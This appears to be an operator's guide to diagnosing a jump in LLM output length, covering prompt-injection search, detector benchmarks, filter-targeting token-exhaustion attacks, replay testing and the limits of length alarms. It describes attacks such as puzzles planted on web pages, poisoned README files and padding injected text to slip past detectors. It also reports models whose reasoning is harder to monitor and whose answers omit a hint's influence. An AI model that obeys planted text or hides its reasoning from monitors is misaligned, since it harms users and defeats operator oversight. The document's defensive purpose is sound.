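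A model's visible answer often leaves out what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer left it out. An operator who reads only answers could easily miss a planted document's effect.

Even the full reasoning may be unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes monitorability as significantly lower "across most output token lengths".

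OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and says the model is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The decline probably doesn't make loops much harder to spot, since a repeated paragraph is obvious to anyone who can read it, but it is a better reason to distrust a model's own explanation of why it kept working.

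### Searching for planted instructions

To look for an injection, the operator should search all the text that reached the model: the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and tool descriptions. *Best practices for monitoring LLM prompt injection attacks to protect sensitive data* (Sobolik, 2024) suggests looking for phrases from common attacks, strange links and messages encoded in hex. The operator should also decode any hex, Base64 or URL-encoded text and search the result, because a model may be able to read an encoded instruction that a plain search misses.

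An exact search can also miss text whose formatting has changed. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) could not rely on exact matches to find attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, because the software had moved the line breaks. Liu instead ran the same tool calls with and without the attack and marked every output that differed. An operator can similarly compare today's documents with copies from before the jump. In the example, this would reveal the puzzle on the kettle's page even though it contains no suspicious phrase.

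A search for known phrases finds only the wording on its list, but a person can check each match in seconds. A classifier is a small model that scores how much a text resembles the attacks in its training data. It can catch new wording, but its score comes with no explanation. Some operators ask a general language model whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't request.

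Liu tested fifteen classifiers and two judges. The table's "caught" columns give the share of attacks each detector found at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean texts. The last two columns give the share of clean tool outputs each detector flagged at its default threshold. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain agents' tool outputs, while BIPIA contains emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | Clean text flagged, AgentDojo | Clean text flagged, τ-bench |
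|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | not given | 5.4% |

A filter's good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its success on that benchmark. On AgentDojo, it gave the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum injection score of 1.00.

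False alarms also depend on the kind of text. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of Liu's clean tool outputs, but in *LongPIBench* (2026), it flagged 41% to 95% of clean long documents, depending on the task. A judge's results can change with the wording of its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four versions of a judge's prompt. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

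Detectors can be especially bad at finding instructions that change only the form of an answer. For example, an instruction to reply in Base64 makes even a correct answer longer, because Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes of text. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 missed 22 of 30 instructions of this type and 25 of 30 that asked for a translation. These samples are small, but with miss rates this high, a clean result is weak evidence that a request contains no such instruction.

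An imperfect detector can still help to explain a jump, because the operator can compare groups of requests instead of judging each one. If the detector's error rates are known, the share of requests with an injection is about

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose an injection detector flags 36% of the requests that led to capped responses and 1% of similar requests that led to normal ones. If it catches 70% of injections and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, about (0.36 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 51% of the capped requests contain an injection. If it catches only 40% on this service, the estimate rises to (0.36 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) = 90%. The share is very uncertain, but the gap between 36% and 1% is a good reason to read the flagged inputs.

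A match doesn't prove that the model followed the text. A document about AI security may quote a well-known attack phrase, or the model may have ignored a phrase that an attacker planted. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injections than Sol, so a planted instruction may have less effect on a newer model. The operator needs to see the instruction's effect in the trace, such as an advertisement it called for or an attempt to solve the puzzle.

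Finding no match doesn't rule out an attack either, since some token-exhaustion attacks, such as the puzzles that Liu, Wang and colleagues used, contain no planted instruction. The detection rates in the table are for fixed, published attacks, and Liu treats them as upper bounds because an attacker could adapt the text to a particular detector.

### Checking the filters

An output filter may stop long responses partway, so the mean output length rises if an update makes the filter more lenient or if the filter stops running. The trace should therefore show which filters ran on each request, along with each filter's version, result and running time, and what the software did when a filter timed out.

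A filter can be switched on and still not check the relevant text. Microsoft runs prompts and responses through classifiers on its Azure platform, but the classifier for jailbreak attempts is optional. Detecting instructions in documents also requires the operator to mark where each document begins and ends. If a developer drops those markers while editing the prompt template, the filter may no longer detect an instruction on the kettle's page.

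The filter's result can be hard to interpret. On Microsoft Tech Community, one user reported that the content filter sometimes caused responses to end as incomplete, with no way to tell whether the prompt or the response had triggered it. Another said the filter's result was always an error. These are isolated reports, but they show why an operator should log filter errors separately from blocked responses.

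If the filter is itself a language model, its tokens can be included in the output count. Suppose a new filter writes an average of 120 tokens of analysis about each response in the hypothetical service. If the logging program adds these tokens to the response's total, the mean rises from 300 to 420, even though no user receives a longer answer. If the program logs the analysis as a separate response, the mean falls to 210.

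An attacker can also target the filter. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, put text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the filter prolong its safety analysis. In tests with eight models as filters, reasoning became 13 to 63 times longer. In 20 of the 48 combinations of model, benchmark and attack version, the filter looped for more than ten repetitions.

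The researchers compared six older attacks, including OverThink and ReasoningBomb, on only one filter. The attacks lengthened its reasoning by at most 1.2 times, because a filter tends to inspect an unrelated puzzle instead of solving it. The puzzle on the kettle's page would therefore probably lengthen the main model's reasoning but not the filter's.

The effect on a whole system depended on where the researchers placed the text, with average slowdowns ranging from 1.6 to 10.3 times. When several agents shared a filter, the slowest check took over 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. These are all laboratory results, and some of the models are old, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

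The tokens from such an attack appear in different places depending on how the filter works. A separate filter makes its own model calls, so the agent's output length needn't change. OpenHands, a coding agent, has the agent's own model assess the risk of each action, which normally takes about 84 reasoning tokens. A poisoned README file increased this 26-fold on average, to roughly 2,200 tokens per action, all in the agent's own output.

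A limit on the filter's tokens can contain the cost, but if the filter reaches it before giving a verdict, the software must either allow or block the action. Allowing it may let an attacker get past the filter, while blocking it keeps legitimate users from finishing their tasks. An operator who finds many filter timeouts on the night of the jump should check whether the software allowed or blocked the actions, and what any allowed actions did.

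### Replaying requests

In a replay, the operator runs stored requests again and changes one condition at a time. A basic test has five steps:

1. Choose a sample of requests that got long responses and a sample that got normal ones, and prepare each exactly as the model received it.
2. Run each request several times under the current conditions, to check that the extra length comes back.
3. Run it the same number of times under the conditions from before the jump.
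4. Return to the current conditions and revert one change, such as the model version, the system prompt, the temperature or a document. Put it back before reverting the next.
5. Compare the mean lengths and cap-saturation rates.

The operator should disable live tools and supply their stored results instead, because the replay might otherwise send a second email or refund an order twice. Running 100 requests five times under each of two conditions, with each response capped at 8,000 tokens, generates at most 8 million tokens and costs at most $200 at $25 per million.

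Replaying the same requests with and without the document is the strongest test of whether it caused the longer output. Only the document differs between the two conditions, so a change in what users ask for can't explain the result, and repeated runs reduce the role of chance. A trace or a string search can show that the document was present, but not whether removing it shortens the response.

The operator has to compare replays with each other, not with the logged lengths. Suppose a lower temperature makes hard requests loop 30% of the time, but the operator suspects a new system prompt. The operator replays 100 requests that looped, once each, with the old prompt. Only about 30 loop again, so the old prompt seems to have stopped the other 70 from looping. But only about 30 would have looped again with the new prompt as well.

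Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this comparison in their test of how well models diagnose failed agent runs. They restore a run to the point before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. From the agent's success rate in these replays, they subtract its success rate when it repeats its original action, which they call a placebo. Of 78 runs selected because the agent had failed the task repeatedly, they excluded 16 because the agent succeeded too often in replays with nothing changed.

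Removing a document also needs a control. If the operator deletes the kettle's page and the reasoning falls from 6,900 tokens to 200, the shorter input could be part of the reason. The operator can rerun the request with a harmless page of the same length, and then with the original page minus the puzzle. If the reasoning stays short both times, the puzzle is very likely the cause.

Two changes can have a larger effect together than separately. Suppose a new model follows instructions more literally, a new prompt asks for more detail, and replays give these mean lengths.

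| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 | 320 |
| New model | 330 | 420 |

The new prompt adds 20 tokens by itself, the new model adds 30, and the remaining 70 tokens of the 120-token jump appear only when both are new. Reverting the prompt therefore removes 90 tokens and reverting the model removes 100. These add up to 190 because both figures include the same 70. Conversely, if either change alone is enough to cause the whole jump, reverting only one has no effect. The operator can detect both situations by also starting from the old conditions and adding one change at a time.

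Replay fails if the operator can't recreate the conditions. The provider may have withdrawn the old model or updated it under the same name. The stored request may lack a document, or the fault may depend on timing. The bug in Anthropic's post-mortem appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so replaying fresh sessions would have missed it.

Replays can also agree with each other and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed the divergence. The test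 involved no language model, and the final result of the task never changed, so it doesn't show how much such errors would affect output length. Even so, the operator should check that replays reproduce the original jump before trusting them.

Agents are harder to replay than single responses because there is no stored result to return if the model makes a different tool call during the replay. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs the changed steps where it can and otherwise uses predicted results, which are weaker evidence. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before one decision fixed and changes only what the model sees at that point, because the later steps of a full rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. Replay also doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues let their diagnosing agent rerun parts of a task, its accuracy in finding the decisive step rose only from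 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Combining the findings

One cause can trigger another. Suppose some responses to questions about the kettle get stuck in a loop until they reach the cap, and the loops stop if the operator either removes the puzzle or restores the old temperature. In that case, the injection triggers the loop and the low temperature allows it to continue. Removing the page would end this jump, but another hard problem could start a similar loop, so the operator should change the temperature as well.

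In the table, "setup" means the operator's or provider's model, prompts and settings.

| Finding | Supports | Weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The traces first differ in the model version, prompt or settings | A changed setup | A change in what users ask for |
| A document contains an instruction, and the long responses carry it out | Prompt injection | A generally wordier model |
| An input matches a known attack phrase, but the response ignores it | An attempted injection | Injection as the cause of that response's length |
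| No phrase or classifier match | Very little | Known attacks, slightly |
| The document search returned nothing, and the added text is mostly unsupported | Hallucination after a failed search | A new tokenizer |
| Capped responses repeat the same text | A reasoning loop, possibly started by an attack | A uniform increase in length |
| The output contains long passages of the system prompt | Prompt leakage, through a request or a template error | Longer reasoning |
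| The extra tokens come from filter calls | A new filter, a counting change or an attack on the filter | Longer answers from the main model |
| An output filter stopped running, and responses it used to cut short now finish | A changed or failed filter | A wordier model |
| Replays get shorter when one change is reverted | That change, alone or with another | Causes that don't depend on it |
| Replays get shorter only without a certain document, and repetition stops too | An injection that triggers a loop, or a harmless document that does | A loop that doesn't depend on the document |
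| Replays are equally long under the old setup | Changed requests, changed documents or an attack | A changed setup |
| Replays under current conditions are not long | Missing state, a cause that has ended, or chance | Nothing until the jump can be reproduced |

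## What length cannot show

Traces and replays take too long to run on every response, so an operator has to choose which responses to examine. An operator who uses output length, the obvious criterion, can find that nearly all the flagged responses are false alarms, and can miss a serious failure completely.

### Length as an alarm

Length is easy to monitor because providers already return a token count with every response. The operator doesn't have to read or store any text, and a length alarm works in any language and when the provider hides the reasoning. The alarm doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, so it can also detect new ones.

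Length may also be the best available sign of an attack. Gu and colleagues point out that several attacks leave the answer correct, so a monitor that checks only answers may miss them. In those cases, the extra computation is the main thing left to observe.

A length alarm reliably finds expensive responses, but it is unreliable evidence of any particular cause. A response of 8,000 tokens costs the same whether it contains a loop or a report that a customer needed.

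### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose 5 of the hypothetical service's 50,000 daily responses come from attacks. The operator sets an alarm at 1,250 tokens, the 99th percentile on a normal day. The alarm catches 90% of the attacks, an average of 4.5 a day, but also flags 1% of the ordinary responses, or 500 a day. Only 0.9% of the flagged responses come from attacks (4.5 / 504.5). If each one takes two minutes to check, reviewers spend about 17 hours a day on them.

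The share of alarms that are real is the alarm's precision:

precision = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here, a is the share of responses that come from attacks, d is the share of attacks that the alarm catches, and f is the share of ordinary responses that it flags. In the table, d stays at 90% and f at 1%.

| Attacks per day | Share of responses | Attacks flagged | Ordinary responses flagged | Precision |
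|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01% | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| 780 | 1.6% | 702 | 492 | 59% |
| 4,000 | 8% | 3,600 | 460 | 89% |

The alarm is equally good in every row, but it is nearly useless in the first and very useful in the last. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict misbehaviour, accounts for the base rate by reporting precision at an assumed rate of 8%. This is the rate of malicious user queries, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Operators who don't know their own attack rate can't calculate the precision of their alarm.

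Published tests of detectors often include a far higher proportion of attacks than an operator is likely to see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

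The researchers then tested detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, so the rates of 90% and 1% assumed for the length alarm are generous. A current language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each of an agent's actions served the user's goal. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent runs.

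Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, precision rose from 7.6% to 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. For a length alarm, the hard cases are long reports, which would cause nearly all of the 500 false alarms. There would be about 1,100 false alarms a day if reports rose from 20% to 44% of requests, and about 2,100 if every response became 40% longer. The alarm would therefore be least reliable during a harmless jump, when the operator is most likely to consult it.

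Raising the threshold can help. Under the lognormal distributions assumed earlier, fewer than one ordinary response a day would exceed 3,000 tokens, so if attacks produced longer responses than that, most alarms at that threshold would be real. Real traffic fits those distributions less neatly. In the puzzle tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, ordinary competition maths questions also produced responses averaging well over 3,000 tokens. On a service that gets many such questions, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would probably miss many attacks.

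### Adding a check for repeated text

The operator could also check the flagged responses for repeated text. Suppose this check flags 80% of attacks and 1% of ordinary responses. If repetition and length are independent, 3.6 attacks and 5 ordinary responses a day trigger both alarms, and precision rises from 0.9% to 42%. But the operator then misses an average of 1.4 of the five daily attacks instead of 0.5.

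Independence here means that long ordinary responses are no more likely to contain repeated text than short ones, which is doubtful. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared measures of repetition on news articles and summaries. On one measure of variety in short word sequences, full articles scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04. The full articles therefore seemed more repetitive, although the same people had written both texts. Measures based on the share of unique words or word sequences were all highly correlated with length. The study measured repetition across many texts joined together, but a single response has the same problem because common words recur as it gets longer.

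Suppose 20% of the ordinary responses over 1,250 tokens are repetitive enough to trigger the check. It then flags 100 of the 500 false alarms instead of 5, and precision is only 3.5%. The check could still flag 1% of ordinary responses overall, so testing it on a random sample of traffic would not reveal the problem. The operator has to test it on long ordinary responses.

A check's result can also depend on length because of how the check works. For example, the detector based on Pipis and colleagues' definition finds long repeating passages only in long responses. A monitor that checks a response repeatedly as the model writes it has more chances to raise a false alarm on a long one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk of such a monitor as the probability that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe response. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance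 of a false alarm, the risk would be about 1% over 10 steps and 9.5% over 100.

Comparing passages of equal length removes much of the link between length and measured repetition. For example, the operator could measure repetition in the last 500 tokens of each flagged response and in 500-token passages from ordinary reports. This comparison would still miss attacks that cause long reasoning without repetition, such as those that use puzzles.

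An injection detector could replace the repetition check, but its value depends on the kind of text it checks. Liu found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench. Even if the detector caught every attack, combining it with the length alarm would give a precision of 64% at the lower false alarm rate and 1.3% at the higher one.

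### Failures that leave length unchanged

Some of the worst failures need very few tokens. A leaked password or API key takes up a few dozen, and an agent needs only one short tool call to obey a planted instruction to forward a file. A false answer can be a single letter. In one example from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a model worked out that the answer to an anatomy question was A, but its visible answer was just "C", which came from an answer key planted in the prompt.

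A strict limit on length doesn't prevent harmful additions either. In *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied what they call excessive responses, which complete the user's task and then add something harmful. These responses don't have to be long. For instance, a user who asks how to free up disk space might get a correct answer followed by a risky command to delete files.

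The researchers limited nine models to 128 tokens per response, which is shorter than the hypothetical service's average short answer. They used an automated search to find harmless-looking prompts that trigger this behaviour.

| Prompts | Excessive responses, normal limit | Excessive responses, 128-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 58% to 76% | 60% to 75% |
| Randomly sampled | 13% to 26% | 13% to 25% |

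The limit made almost no difference, which shows that a harmful addition easily fits into 128 tokens. These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in normal traffic, because the researchers built their prompts around risky topics and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old.

Length is also a poor guide to whether a model's answer matches its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. The median reasoning length was 4,276 tokens when only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and 4,832 when the answer mentioned it too. A randomly chosen case from the second group had longer reasoning than one from the first only about 53% of the time. Within each model, the difference in length was not significant.

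About 6.5% of these cases hit an output cap, and those cases showed the mismatch more often. The cap may have created some of the apparent mismatches by cutting off the part of the answer that would have mentioned the hint.

Even a large change in length can leave the mean almost unchanged if another change offsets it. Suppose 780 responses run to the cap on the same night that a new instruction makes all the others 40% shorter. The mean is then 302 tokens, almost the same as before. The operator would see nothing unusual in the bill, although the median would have fallen sharply and the cap-saturation rate would have risen from zero to 1.6%.

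An attacker can also keep each response below the alarm threshold of 1,250 tokens. A response of 1,200 tokens is still 900 tokens longer than average, and about 6,700 of them a day, or one every 13 seconds, would account for the whole jump in the mean.

If a detector relies on the length of text that an attacker can write, the attacker can change that length to avoid detection. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, which was shorter in the attacked runs of the AgentDrift benchmark. When they added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the share of attacks caught fell from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for another. They did not test whether the longer planted texts would still have fooled an agent. In the AgentDojo benchmark, tool outputs were slightly longer in the attacked runs than in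 the harmless ones, so the link between length and attack learned on one benchmark was reversed on the other.

### Caps instead of detectors

If length alarms are unreliable, an operator could limit how much the model can write instead of trying to identify attacks. Gu and colleagues favour this approach. A cap doesn't classify requests, so an attacker can't get past it by making an attack look harmless, which is how the puzzles got past detectors. The operator also doesn't have to distinguish attacks from hard but legitimate questions, which can be impossible to do from their resource use.

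A detector may get worse over time because attackers can keep adapting their prompts until it misses them. A cap restricts legitimate requests that exceed the limit, but the operator can control how many by choosing the limit.

Only a limit enforced by the serving software guarantees that a response stays within a set length. Gu and colleagues describe a prompt that asks models to reason concisely, which shortened responses by about 48%, and a training method that shortened reasoning on school maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Both can save money, but a model may still exceed the requested length, and a malicious user may be able to override the instruction.

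The main objection to caps is that they cut off legitimate work. Suppose the operator responds to 780 runaway responses a day by lowering the cap from 8,000 to 1,000 tokens. The new cap also truncates about 1,350 ordinary reports, or 14% of them, so it interrupts more good responses than bad ones. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that caps do little harm where there is a natural maximum, such as the number of objects in a road scene, but much more harm in reasoning, because nobody knows how hard the next legitimate question will be.

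A cap on each response also does little to limit the total. The hypothetical service capped responses at 8,000 tokens throughout the jump. If every response reached that cap, the service would generate 400 million tokens a day, 27 times the usual 15 million. An agent that makes 100 calls could generate 800,000 tokens on a single task without exceeding the cap. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within every local cap and still overload the system, so the operator also needs to limit the total for each task and account.

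Limits on the total have drawbacks too. Gu and colleagues tested a different kind of system, in which small devices pass difficult inputs to a shared cloud model. Limits on each source failed to contain an attacker who used many identities. Adding a limit on all untrusted requests together cut the 99th-percentile response time for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated sources, up from 2.8%.

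The strongest objection to caps is that they limit the cost of long outputs without revealing why the outputs grew. With the cap at 1,000 tokens, the hypothetical service's mean output length would fall from 420 tokens to about 304, and the jump would seem to be over. But the model would still fail to finish 780 responses a day. If a planted document caused these failures, it would still be in the document store, and its author could change its instruction from solving a puzzle to sending out customer data.

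Lowering the cap can also destroy evidence. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the repetition detector can no longer find a repeating passage longer than 51 tokens, because the response ends before the passage has repeated enough times. A loop, a puzzle and a long report all appear in the logs as 1,000 tokens with the stop reason `max_tokens`. An operator who lowers the cap to control costs should keep the full inputs of the capped requests and replay a sample of them under the old cap.
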